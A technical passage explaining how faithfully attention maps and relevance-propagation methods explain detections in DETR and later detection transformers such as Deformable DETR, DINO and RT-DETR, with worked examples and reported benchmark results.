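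The disagreement over altered weights also applies to DETR. Each head computes its output, which is 32 numbers, from 850 weights that add up to 1. If we could set the weights freely, we would have 850 numbers to choose and only 33 equations to satisfy. That would leave at least 817 independent ways to alter the map slightly without changing the output, which favours Jain and Wallace. But DETR can't set the weights freely. Once the encoder has produced the keys, the whole map depends on the 32 numbers in the query vector $q_i$. With 32 numbers to choose and 32 to match, any small change to the map generally changes the output, which favours Wiegreffe and Pinter.

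DETR also depends on attention more than some of the text classifiers do. On two sets of news articles, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the learned weights with equal ones, and F1 fell by less than 0.01. They reasonably concluded that such tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. If we did the same to DETR's cross-attention, all 100 queries would receive the same vector from the image in each layer, and they could hardly use it to find 100 different objects.

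### A measurement from speech recognition

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest measurement of cross-attention in another encoder-decoder model. In these speech-to-text models, an encoder processes a recording and a decoder writes the text, using cross-attention to gather information from the encoder's output. The team trained one model to transcribe English and used two larger existing models that transcribe and translate both English and Italian.

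To find out which moments of a recording mattered for each piece of output text, researchers masked random parts of the recording 20,000 times and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They repeated the test on the encoder's output by setting random vectors to zero, and compared both sets of importance scores with the attention weights. The second comparison isn't affected by how the encoder mixes information between positions, because the decoder attends directly to the encoder's output vectors.

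When the attention weights were averaged over heads and layers, their correlation with the importance of the recording's parts was between 0.49 and 0.63, depending on the model, language and task. Their correlation with the importance of the encoder's vectors was between 0.52 and 0.75. In the English-only model the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.75, so encoder mixing seems to matter there. The match was still far from perfect at the encoder's output, where mixing can't be the cause. The remaining gap presumably comes from the decoder, including the value vectors and the residual path. Missing signs can't explain it, because the importance scores ignored the direction of each change.

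In the last layer of the English-only model, individual heads had correlations of 0.32 to 0.52 with the recording's importance scores, and averaging their attention raised the correlation to 0.59. Averaging hides differences between heads, but it also seems to cancel some of their noise. The choice of layer mattered much more, since averaging the heads in the first layer gave a correlation of only 0.11.

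Papi and colleagues treat these correlations as percentages, which is where the "half" in the title comes from. Taken literally, this overstates how much attention explains, because a correlation of 0.5 means that a straight-line fit accounts for only a quarter of the variation, and 0.75 corresponds to 56%. However, the masking method makes errors of its own, which would tend to lower the correlation.

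Their deletion test is easier to interpret. They removed the highest-ranked moments of each recording and measured how much the transcript worsened, on a scale up to 100 where higher scores mean better explanations. Attention scored 41.2. The importance scores from masking reached 52.9 at the same time resolution, and 91.3 when they could also distinguish sound frequencies. Attention was therefore the weaker explanation even at the same resolution, though much of the gap to the best score comes from its coarseness, and DETR's maps are also coarse.

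### What carries over to detectors

All of the omissions apply to DETR because they follow from its design, but their sizes may be quite different from those measured in other models. A transcript mostly follows the order of the recording, whereas DETR has to sort out overlapping objects and predicts all of them at once. Neither the text and speech experiments nor the sign test tested a detector, although the sign test's image models took their image regions from one (Faster R-CNN). So we can't apply the 45% violation rate or the correlation of about 0.5 to a map of the cat.

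There is some evidence that training can change how faithful these maps are. Xiang and colleagues report that training DETR-like models to keep their cross-attention spatially concentrated made the maps more faithful and improved detection.

In DETR, what a cross-attention map leaves out depends largely on where the encoder moves information. In the few examples that Carion and colleagues plotted, the encoder's attention seemed to stay largely within one object. If that is typical, a cross-attention map could correctly show which animal the detector used but be misleading about whether it used the head or the legs. If the encoder also carries information from the couch into the cells on the cat, a map that covers only the cat could hide the couch's contribution to the label.

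## What becomes of the map in newer detectors?

Only some detection transformers produce a map with a weight for every cell. Many later ones use deformable attention, which samples the encoded image at a few points and gives the remaining cells no weight. *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) describes this design as widely adopted in both the encoder and the decoder's cross-attention.

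### Why detectors gave up the full map

DETR is weak on small objects partly because its cells are large. Smaller cells would help, but every cell in the encoder attends to every other cell, so the computation grows with the square of the number of cells. The cat photograph's 850 cells make about 720,000 pairs. In *Deformable DETR*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020) wanted to use four grids at once, with cells of 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels. For the same photograph, these grids have 17,821 cells in total, which would make about 318 million pairs.

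Dense attention is also slow to train. Its weights start out almost even over all cells, and Zhu and colleagues argue that DETR needs so many epochs because the weights have to become concentrated on a few places. Deformable attention samples a fixed number of points regardless of how fine the grid is. After 50 epochs, their model scored 43.8 AP, against 36.2 for a finer-grid DETR that they trained for the same number of epochs with the same classification loss and number of queries. On small objects, their model scored 26.4 and the finer-grid DETR scored 16.3.

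### Deformable attention step by step

For each query, a cross-attention layer in Deformable DETR works as follows:

1. A linear layer turns the object query into a reference point, a position in the image that serves as a first guess at the centre of the box.
2. Another linear layer takes the query's current vector and outputs offsets and weights. Each offset is a horizontal and a vertical displacement from the reference point, and leads to one sampling point.
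3. Sampling points usually fall between cell centres, so the network interpolates, mixing the vectors of the four nearest cells according to how close they are. A point at column 10.3 and row 6.8 takes 56% of its vector from the cell at column 10, row 7, and the rest from the other three.
4. Each head multiplies its interpolated vectors by their weights and adds them up. The layer then combines the heads as in DETR.

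Write $z_i$ for the query's current vector (the sum $x_i+p_i$ from DETR), $c_i$ for its reference point and $E^{l}(\cdot)$ for the interpolated encoder vector at a point on grid $l$. One head then computes

$$\Delta_i=W_\Delta z_i+b_\Delta,\qquad a_i=\mathrm{softmax}(W_a z_i+b_a)$$

$$o_i=\sum_{l=1}^{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_{ilk}\,W_V\,E^{l}\big(c_i+\Delta_{ilk}\big)$$

With 8 heads, 4 grids and 4 points per grid, each query has 128 samples per layer. Each sample uses at most four cells, so the layer uses at most 512 of the 17,821 cells for that query, or less than 3%.

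The weights are on a different scale from DETR's. Each head's 16 sample weights add up to 1, so their average is 0.0625. A weight of 0.05 is below average here, whereas in DETR it was about 40 times the average.

### Weights without a comparison

In DETR, a cell gets a large weight when its key matches the query, so a bright cell at least means that something about its content or position matched. The formula for $a_i$, by contrast, contains no key. The layer computes the offsets and weights from the query's vector alone and only then samples the image features, so a large weight doesn't indicate a match at that point. If we replaced the encoder's vectors around a sampling point with vectors from a blank wall just before the layer ran, the weight would stay the same, although the value it multiplies would change. In DETR, the weight would generally change too.

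The first decoder layer is the extreme case. In the basic version of Deformable DETR, the query vectors that enter this layer are the same for every image. The layer therefore samples the same points with the same weights for any two images of the same size, so a plot of its attention contains no information about what either image shows.

In later layers, by contrast, the query's vector holds information from earlier samples. If the first three layers sampled parts of a cat, the fourth layer's weights can reflect that. The weights are more like predictions of where useful information will be, and they may be wrong.

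Zhu and colleagues describe deformable attention as equivalent to ordinary attention when the sampling points cover every location, and Xiang and colleagues, who use both kinds as explanations, also treat dense attention this way. I think this is right about the weighted sum, but it leaves out how the weights are computed, which matters if we want to read them as evidence of a match.

Sampling does make one thing clearer. In a DETR map, hundreds of nearly dark cells each contribute a little, and together they can contribute a lot. With deformable attention, a cell that no sample draws on adds exactly nothing to the layer's sum. (The encoder may still have moved information from that cell to one that the layer does sample.)

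Zhu and colleagues plotted the last decoder layer's sampling points for a few example images. The points adapted to the object's size and shape and covered all of it, whereas DETR's attention focused on the extremities. They also plotted each output's gradient with respect to the pixels. The box's horizontal position and width depended mainly on pixels at the object's left and right edges, and its vertical position and height on those at the top and bottom edges. The predicted class also depended on pixels inside the object. Zhu and colleagues guess that the sampling points cover the interior because the model needs it to predict the class. That may be right, but the points can also cover the object for a reason unrelated to the evidence the model uses.

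### Queries that carry a box

In a refined version of Deformable DETR, each decoder layer corrects the box from the previous layer. The centre of the previous box becomes the new reference point, and the network multiplies the offsets by that box's width and height. For example, the left-hand cat's box is centred 26% of the way across the photograph and 54% of the way down. An offset of 0.25 box widths to the right and 0.4 box heights upwards gives a point 38% across and 19% down, still inside the box.

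Zhu and colleagues also chose the initial offsets so that every point starts inside the previous box. The eight heads point in eight directions, and each head's four points lie at 1/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2 of the box's width or height from its centre. The sampling points therefore spread over the current box even before training. Training can move them anywhere, since nothing limits the offsets, but the overlap between the points and the predicted box comes partly from the design. Zhu and colleagues expected the two to correlate strongly even in their basic model, because it predicts each box relative to the reference point.

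These points overlap the detector's own estimate of the box, which may be wrong. If the fifth layer mistakenly puts the cat's box on the couch, the sixth layer's points will tend to fall on the couch too.

*DAB-DETR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) brought boxes into dense attention. The researchers plotted how strongly DETR's object queries matched the positional encoding of each cell. Some queries had two or more peaks, and others covered areas much too large or too small. The researchers suspected that these patterns were why DETR trains slowly. Difficulty in learning the queries seemed a less likely cause, because giving DETR already trained queries barely sped up training.

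In DAB-DETR, each object query is a box with centre $(x_i,y_i)$, width $w_i$ and height $h_i$, and every decoder layer updates these four numbers. The positional part of the attention score for a cell at $(x,y)$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\left(\mathrm{PE}(x)\cdot\mathrm{PE}(x_i)\,\frac{\bar w_i}{w_i}+\mathrm{PE}(y)\cdot\mathrm{PE}(y_i)\,\frac{\bar h_i}{h_i}\right)$$

Here PE is the sine and cosine encoding, $D$ is the vector length, and $\bar w_i$ and $\bar h_i$ are reference sizes that the network predicts from the query's content. Dividing by a larger width makes the score fall off more slowly horizontally, so a wide box gets a wide bright area. One version of the model scored 45.7 AP when complete, 45.0 without the size adjustment, and 44.0 without the layer-by-layer updates.

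DAB-DETR still has a full map, and its weights still depend on a comparison with each cell's content. But the positional factor in each weight now depends on the current box, so when the map covers the cat, it does so partly because an earlier layer had already put a box there.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DINO*, moved the first estimate out of the decoder. A small detection module scores the encoder's cells and predicts a box from each, and the boxes from the highest-scoring cells become the starting boxes for DINO's 900 queries. Zhang and colleagues kept the content part of each query as a learned vector, the same for every image, because a cell may cover several objects or only part of one, and its content could mislead the decoder. In their comparison, selecting both boxes and content from the encoder raised AP from 44.9 to 46.5, while selecting only the boxes raised it to 47.0.

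A DETR query has no information about the cat until the first cross-attention step, but a DINO query may start with a good box around it. When it does, the decoder's cross-attention map can't show how the detector first located the cat. We would instead have to explain why the encoder's cell got a high score and produced that box.

Robinson and colleagues developed RF-DETR, which also selects its starting queries from the encoder. They found that they could remove all the decoder layers and use the encoder's proposals as detections, which leaves no cross-attention to plot. This works because training applies a loss to those proposals and to every decoder layer. The decoder still improves the result, as removing just the last decoder layer of the smallest model lowered AP by about 2 points.

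### Rebuilding a picture from samples

The most direct picture shows the sampling points themselves. Zhu and colleagues draw each point as a dot whose colour gives its weight, and put the points from all four grids in one image. To get a heat map instead, Xiang and colleagues use three steps:

1. They start with an empty grid for each scale and add each sample's weight to the cell at its position.
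2. They enlarge each grid to the size of the image, blending neighbouring cells.
3. They average the enlarged grids.

The rebuilt map looks like a DETR map, but its dark areas have a different meaning. A dark cell in DETR was compared with the query and got a low weight, whereas a dark area in the rebuilt map is usually one that the layer never sampled. We therefore can't conclude that the area was irrelevant to the detection.

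Putting a weight into a single cell also loses the point's exact position. On the coarsest grid, a cell covers about 38 by 38 pixels of the original cat photograph, so rounding can move a point by up to 19 pixels in each direction. Blending then spreads the point's weight over a larger area, including pixels that may not have contributed to the sample.

Enlarging the grids also makes samples from coarser grids count for more in the map. Suppose a sample on the finest grid and one on the coarsest both have a weight of 0.1 in the attention sum. After enlargement, their spots have almost the same peak brightness, but the coarse one covers 64 times the area and contributes 64 times as much to the map's total. The coarse sample therefore counts for far more when we measure the share of the map inside a box. Dividing each enlarged grid by its increase in area would correct this, but Xiang and colleagues'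 formula averages the grids without this step.

### The detectors in use in 2025 and 2026

Much of the work on detection transformers now aims to make them faster. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) lists RT-DETR (and its successors up to RT-DETRv4), D-FINE, DEIM, LW-DETR and RF-DETR among the real-time models.

*DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) introduces RT-DETR. Its encoder applies self-attention only to the coarsest of three grids and combines the grids with convolutions, which require less computation. The model then selects 300 encoder vectors as starting queries. Zhao and colleagues noticed that selecting by class score alone often picks vectors with poor boxes, so they trained the model to make class scores agree with box quality.

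*RT-DETRv2* (2024) keeps the decoder's deformable attention but allows a different number of sampling points on each grid. It also offers a version that rounds the offsets and skips interpolation, so the network can run on more kinds of hardware. In that version, each sample reads a single cell, which lets a rebuilt map place the sample's weight exactly.

*D-FINE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on RT-DETR and gives each head 3, 6 and 3 points on the three grids. It also replaces the residual connection after cross-attention with a gate that sets how much of the old query vector and of the cross-attention result to keep. The attention weights don't show how much of the result the gate lets through, so a sample with a large weight can still contribute little.

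RF-DETR uses deformable cross-attention with interpolation and has two to six decoder layers, depending on the model's size. Its backbone is DINOv2, a pretrained image transformer unrelated to the detector DINO. Image regions therefore exchange information through self-attention in the backbone, and a map of the decoder's samples does not show this exchange.

| Detector | What cross-attention reads | What each query starts from |
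|---|---|---|
| DETR | All cells | A learned vector |
| DAB-DETR | All cells | A learned box |
| Deformable DETR (basic version) | Sampled points | A learned vector and reference point |
| DINO | Sampled points | A box from the encoder and a learned vector |
| RT-DETR, D-FINE | Sampled points | A vector and box from the encoder |
| RF-DETR | Sampled points | A proposal from the encoder |

Research on explaining detectors lags behind these models. Xiang and colleagues tested their maps on DETR, Conditional DETR, DAB-DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO, all from 2022 or earlier. Three of those five have full cross-attention maps, but RT-DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR do not.

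## How is relevance traced through the decoder and encoder?

DETR's encoder mixes information between cells before passing them to the decoder, so a cell with low weight on the cross-attention map can still supply much of a query's information. If we knew how much each cell had contributed to every other cell, we could pass the map's weights back through the encoder to correct the map. Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed a way to do this for DETR that also accounts for how the attention affects the predicted class. Their method builds on a simpler one called attention rollout.

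### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout for text models that use only self-attention. It treats each attention weight as the share of information that one token (a word, or in DETR a cell) takes from another. It also assumes that the residual path supplies half of each layer's result. If $A^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, then

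$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

Multiplying the matrices adds up the contributions of every route information could have taken between two tokens. Suppose cell A's attention weight on cell B is 0.6 in the second layer, and B's weight on cell C is 0.5 in the first. Halving both weights and multiplying them gives 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, which this route adds to C's share of A.

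To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer text model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout hardly helped on a second model, a sentiment classifier, where its correlation with the words' gradients was 0.13, against 0.09 for raw attention.

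Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. For example, it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as an account of how attention passes information along, not of how the vectors inside the network change.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, raised more serious objections to rollout. It uses only the attention weights, so it gives the same map for every class. It also adds routes that counted against a class to routes that supported it, when the two should partly cancel. They found that rollout often highlights irrelevant parts of the input.

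Rollout is still useful when we want to know where information could have gone. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to an image classifier because it directly summarises the model's own attention matrices. But when a photograph has five detected objects, we usually want to know what mattered for one of them.

### Bringing in the class score

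In their 2020 method, Chefer and colleagues combined the idea of rollout with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score for one class and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays the same. If $c_{ij}$ is what input $j$ contributed to unit $i$ (the input's value times its weight), the basic rule is

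$$R_j=\sum_i R_i\,\frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{ik}}$$

If a unit has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to the unit, they receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25.

The 2020 method only handles self-attention, so it has no rule for tracing relevance from DETR's decoder to its encoder. It also needs special code for every layer of the network. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) drops LRP and adds rules for attention between two sets of tokens. The new version needs only the attention weights and their gradients. In removal tests on transformers other than DETR, it did about as well as the version with LRP.

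### Three relevance matrices

For DETR, the 2021 method keeps three matrices. It updates them while going through the attention layers in the order in which the network runs them. With $e$ for the encoder's cells and $d$ for the decoder's queries, they are:

| Matrix | Size for the cat photograph | Starting value | Meaning of entry $(i,j)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^{ee}$, cell to cell | 850 × 850 | Identity | Relevance of cell $j$ to cell $i$ |
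| $R^{dd}$, query to query | 100 × 100 | Identity | Relevance of query $j$ to query $i$ |
| $R^{de}$, query to cell | 100 × 850 | Zeros | Relevance of cell $j$ to query $i$ |

The starting values describe the network before any attention, when each cell and each query contains only itself and no query has any information from the image. There is no fourth matrix for the relevance of queries to cells, because the encoder receives no input from the decoder.

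At each layer, the method first turns the eight heads' attention matrices $A_h$ into one weighted matrix. Let $y$ be the score that we want to explain, such as the "cat" score of the query that reported the left-hand cat. Then

$$\bar A=\frac18\sum_{h=1}^{8}\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h}\odot A_h\right)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the matrices entry by entry. Each attention weight is therefore multiplied by how much the cat score would change if that weight rose slightly.

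This partly makes up for the value vectors that the raw map leaves out. A head's output is $o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$, so the gradient for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

which depends on the value vector $v_j$ and on everything the decoder does afterwards. In the earlier example of two cells with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the gradients are 0.2 and 5, so the dimmer cell now comes out ahead.

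Before the heads are averaged, the maximum with zero removes every product that would lower the score. Suppose a cell has a product of 0.2 in one head, −0.2 in another and 0 in the other six. Its net effect is roughly zero, but its weighted attention is 0.2 / 8 = 0.025.

All of these numbers belong to a single detection. For example, the cat query's class score doesn't depend on where the couch query attends in the last cross-attention step, so the couch query's row in that weighted matrix is zero. To explain all five detections in the photograph, we need five backward passes and five sets of matrices.

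### Updating the matrices

In the encoder, each self-attention layer updates the cell-to-cell matrix:

$$R^{ee}\leftarrow R^{ee}+\bar A\,R^{ee}$$

The first term keeps what was there already, as the residual path does. The second adds what each cell took from the others, including what the others had taken earlier. After two layers, with weighted matrices $\bar A_1$ and $\bar A_2$, the result is

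$$R^{ee}=I+\bar A_1+\bar A_2+\bar A_2\bar A_1$$

Here $I$ is the cell's own content, $\bar A_1$ and $\bar A_2$ are what it received in layers 1 and 2, and the product is what reached it in two steps, through another cell.

The decoder's self-attention needs two updates, because a query that takes information from another query also takes what that query had gathered from the image:

$$R^{dd}\leftarrow R^{dd}+\bar A\,R^{dd},\qquad R^{de}\leftarrow R^{de}+\bar A\,R^{de}$$

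If the couch query attended to cells on the couch in the first decoder layer, and the cat query took information from the couch query in the second, those cells can gain relevance for the cat, which a raw cross-attention map can't show.

Before each cross-attention update, the method normalises the two self-attention matrices. It subtracts the identity from $R^{ee}$, divides each row of the remainder by its sum, and adds the identity back:

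$$\bar R^{ee}=I+\mathrm{rownorm}\left(R^{ee}-I\right)$$

It normalises $R^{dd}$ in the same way. Chefer and colleagues normalise because multiplying by the gradients makes the entries very small. Without this step, a cell's own content would outweigh everything it took from other cells. After normalisation, each row adds up to 2, with 1 for the cell itself and 1 for its context.

The method fixes this equal split rather than measuring it. If the encoder barely changed one cell and almost completely overwrote another, both rows would still get 1 for the cell itself and 1 for the context. The method can show which other cells contributed most to a cell, but it is a poor measure of their total contribution.

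The cross-attention update then joins the two sides:

$$R^{de}\leftarrow R^{de}+(\bar R^{dd})^{\top}\,\bar A\,\bar R^{ee}$$

Multiplying by $\bar R^{ee}$ passes each cell's relevance back to the cells that it took information from. Multiplying by the transpose of $\bar R^{dd}$ accounts for earlier mixing among the queries. The transpose has a slightly surprising effect: the row for query $j$ also picks up attention from queries that had taken information from $j$. (The decoder's self-attention update covers the opposite direction, in which $j$ takes information from others.)

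The whole procedure for one detection is:

1. Run DETR, choose a query and a class score, and compute the gradient of that score for every attention weight.
2. Update $R^{ee}$ through the six encoder layers.
3. In each of the six decoder layers, apply the two self-attention updates, normalise, and apply the cross-attention update.
4. Take row $j$ of $R^{de}$, where $j$ is the number of the chosen query, and lay its 850 values out on the image grid.

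Row $j$ is the relevance map for the detection from query $j$. For example, if query 17 detected the left-hand cat, row 17 is the map for that detection, provided that we computed the gradients from query 17's "cat" score.

### An example with three cells

Suppose there are only three cells and one cross-attention layer, and the queries have exchanged nothing, so the query-to-query matrix is the identity. The weighted cross-attention for our query is $[0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0]$. The normalised context rows from the encoder are $[0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0]$, $[0,\ 0.2,\ 0.8]$ and $[0,\ 0,\ 1]$. Adding the identity gives

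$$\bar R^{ee}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5&0\\0&1.2&0.8\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the query's relevance is

$$[0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0]\;\bar R^{ee}=[0.15,\ 0.65,\ 0.4]$$

The third cell received no direct attention, but it gets a relevance of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 because the second cell took most of its context from the third. The second cell gets 0.1 × 0.5 from the first cell and 0.5 × 1.2 from itself, for a total of 0.65.

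Every row of $\bar R^{ee}$ sums to 2, so the total has doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 and only the proportions are meaningful. The second cell's share has fallen from 83% to 54%, and the third cell now has 33%.

### The COCO test

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on DETR by treating its relevance maps as object outlines. They used the 5,000 images of the COCO validation set and a standard DETR trained only on boxes and class names. For each query with a class probability above 50%, they computed the relevance map and split it into foreground and background with Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best separates high values from low ones. They then enlarged the result to the image's size and compared it with the annotated outline.

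Several other methods went through the same steps. Raw attention is the cross-attention map from the last layer. The rollout baseline multiplies that map by the rollouts of the encoder's and decoder's self-attention. Grad-CAM, originally developed for convolutional networks, uses gradients to weight the last layer's heads. Partial LRP weights those heads by their LRP scores instead, following *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used LRP to compare heads but did not carry the scores back to the input. "Transformer attribution" adapts the 2020 method.

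| Method | AP | AP on medium objects | AP on large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 |
| Transformer attribution | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The new method clearly performed best, and its lead was much wider on large objects than on medium ones. Raw attention did worse on large objects, as we would expect if it concentrates on extremities. A few bright cells cover a reasonable part of a medium-sized dog but only a small part of a bus that fills the picture.

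Rollout starts from the same map as raw attention and adds the mixing in the encoder and decoder, but AP falls from 5.6 to 0.1. One likely reason is that after six layers, the residual path by itself preserves only 1/64 of a token's own share, so a query's rollout map can consist mostly of other queries' attention. Tracing where information went seems to make the map worse here unless we also know which information affected the detection.

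### Which parts of the method matter?

Chefer and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | AP | AP on medium objects | AP on large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 |
| No normalisation | 11.7 | 13.9 | 20.9 |
| Cross-attention update without $\bar R^{dd}$ and $\bar R^{ee}$ | 11.5 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Each update replaces the old matrix instead of adding to it | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

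The third version adds up the weighted cross-attention without passing relevance back through the encoder, yet it scores 11.5, compared with 5.6 for raw attention. Correcting for earlier mixing in the encoder and among the queries adds only another 1.6 points. Without normalisation, this correction adds just 0.2, presumably because the context entries are so small.

Most of the improvement must therefore come from something else. The 11.5 version still weights attention by its gradients, combines all six cross-attention layers, and passes relevance between queries after they have attended to the image. The other methods in the comparison used only the last cross-attention map, so some of the lead may come from using more layers. Chefer and colleagues did not remove the gradients or the extra layers separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

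Replacing each matrix instead of adding to it lowers the score to 0.1. The addition represents the residual path in this method, so without it each layer discards what the token already contained.

### How demanding was the test?

An AP of 13.1 sounds low, and it was measured with a lenient threshold. COCO normally counts a mask as correct only if its IoU with the annotated outline is at least 0.5. Chefer and colleagues lowered this minimum to 0.2, reasoning that these maps are not meant to be segmentations and often have holes. A mask that lies inside an object and covers only a fifth of it reaches 0.2, as does a mask over the whole cat photograph if the left-hand cat fills about half of its bounding box.

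They explain the choice in a footnote, saying that with a stricter threshold the other methods were only slightly better than chance and their own was "only 2-3 times better than chance". The paper gives no AP figures for the stricter threshold. For comparison, DETR's segmentation extension, which is trained on human-made outlines, reached a mask AP of 31.1 at the usual thresholds.

Chefer and colleagues also did not report a separate score for small objects, because DETR's boxes for them were not good enough. The overall AP of 13.1 is lower than the scores for medium and large objects, which suggests that it includes the small ones.

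These conditions applied to every method, so the ranking is fair within the limits of the test. But the test measures how well a map overlaps the object, while our original question was which parts of the image the output depended on. If a detector recognised a giraffe from its head alone, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the head and score poorly, while a map that covered the whole giraffe would score well.

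Carion and colleagues' examples suggest that the encoder's attention stays largely within one object. The encoder correction, which passes relevance back through the encoder, would therefore tend to spread relevance from a few bright cells over the rest of the object and produce a better outline. Consistent with this, the correction raised AP by 4.1 points on large objects and only 0.6 on medium ones. The spread might reflect evidence that the model used, since the gradients favour connections that raised the class score, or it might just reflect the encoder's tendency to group an object's cells together. A mask score can't distinguish between these two explanations.

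A more direct test would be to remove the highlighted regions and check whether the detection changes. Chefer and colleagues ran such tests on an image classifier and two models that answer questions about images, but not on DETR.

### What the relevance map still leaves out

The map explains the class, not the box. The gradients come from a class score, so a cell that helped DETR place the cat's left edge counts as relevant only if it also raised the "cat" score. We could compute gradients for a box coordinate instead, but then removing the negative values would make little sense. A positive gradient for the box's horizontal centre means that more attention would move the box to the right. Keeping only positive values would discard whatever moved the box to the left, although influences in both directions may have been needed to place it correctly.

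The gradients help with the sign problem in raw attention by filtering out negative contributions, but this also hides evidence against the class. If the cells on the couch made "cat" less likely, they can look just as dark as cells that had no effect.

The tracing also stops at the backbone's output. Since each output cell's receptive field is much larger than its patch on the map, the pixels that mattered may lie well outside the highlighted area.

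The method also takes the attention pattern as given. It measures how much the attention weights on the cat's ear raised the score, but it doesn't trace why the query matched the ear.

### Newer relevance rules

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, addressed several of these problems by returning to LRP and deriving new rules for attention. When a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, their rule gives half of the relevance to each. The half that goes to the weight then passes through the softmax by another rule:

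$$R_i=x_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the score that entered the softmax, $s_i$ is the resulting weight, and $R'$ is the relevance arriving from the next layer. The relevance continues back to the queries and keys that produced the score, so the explanation covers why the attention fell where it did. Relevance can also be negative.

On a vision transformer that classifies images, AttnLRP scored 6.19 in a removal test, ahead of the 2021 method (2.60) and rollout (1.31). *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed a more stable form of LRP that treats the attention weights as constants. This scored 2.53, but it reached 6.06 when Achtibat and colleagues added AttnLRP's noise-reducing rule for linear layers. For this vision model, that rule therefore seems to have mattered far more than tracing relevance through the softmax.

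Their closest experiment to DETR used Flan-T5, a language model with an encoder, a decoder and cross-attention between them, to answer questions about a passage. AttnLRP and the 2021 method both gave the highest score to a word in the annotated answer 94% of the time. AttnLRP's positive scores matched the full answer better, with an IoU of 0.84 against 0.53, because the older method had more background noise. Like the COCO test, this experiment measures agreement with an annotation.

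Position would complicate applying such rules to DETR. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that existing LRP methods for transformers assign no relevance to the positional encodings, and shows on an image classifier that including them highlights more of the object. In DETR, some of the relevance for a detection should therefore go to these encodings and to the object queries rather than to any cell. This relevance might show how much the detection depended on the query's usual position, but a map of the cells alone would omit it.

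Researchers have applied LRP to convolutional detectors. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes its use with YOLO, and *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) uses it on SSD. The 2024 paper notes that there is no best practice for applying LRP to detectors. It also starts from the class probabilities and leaves the box unexplained. LRP has rules for convolutional layers, so in principle it could continue through DETR's backbone to the pixels.

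Nobody seems to have published work applying AttnLRP to a detection transformer, but more general tools may make this easier. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that machine-learning software already records for computing gradients, which avoids writing a separate version for each architecture. Other recent work has been limited to classifiers. For example, *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) modifies rollout by multiplying each attention weight by scores for the two tokens it connects, so a connection counts most when both tokens matter to the chosen class.

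### Deformable attention

There also seems to be no published relevance rule for deformable attention, which most current detection transformers use. The 2021 method needs a matrix with a weight for every pair of query and cell, but a deformable layer has only a short list of sampling points for each query.

We could build such a matrix by multiplying each sample's weight by its gradient and dividing the result among the four cells that the sample draws on. The updates would then work as before, but they would account only for the weights. A deformable layer also predicts where to sample, and moving a point from the cat to the couch can change the prediction while every weight stays the same. A complete rule would also have to assign some relevance to the sampling positions.

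Size is another obstacle. The four grids for the cat photograph together have 17,821 cells, so the cell-to-cell matrix would have about 318 million entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, it would take about 1.3 gigabytes for each detection we wanted to explain. Each layer's matrix would be mostly zeros, but multiplying the matrices together would gradually replace the zeros with other values.

Xiang and colleagues plot the sampled weights directly, without tracing them back through the encoder. They discuss the 2021 method but leave it out of their experiments, even for the three detectors with full cross-attention maps. Their experiments therefore don't test whether tracing relevance explains a detection more faithfully than the attention weights alone.

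## How do gradient and masking methods explain a single detection?

Most current detection transformers have no full attention matrix from which to trace relevance, but gradient and masking methods can explain their detections without attention weights. Gradient methods measure how sensitive one output is to the features at each place in the image. Masking methods hide parts of the image and record how the detection changes. Researchers developed both mainly on convolutional detectors. On DETR, we can use them as a separate check on the cross-attention map.

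### Grad-CAM and the wrong cat

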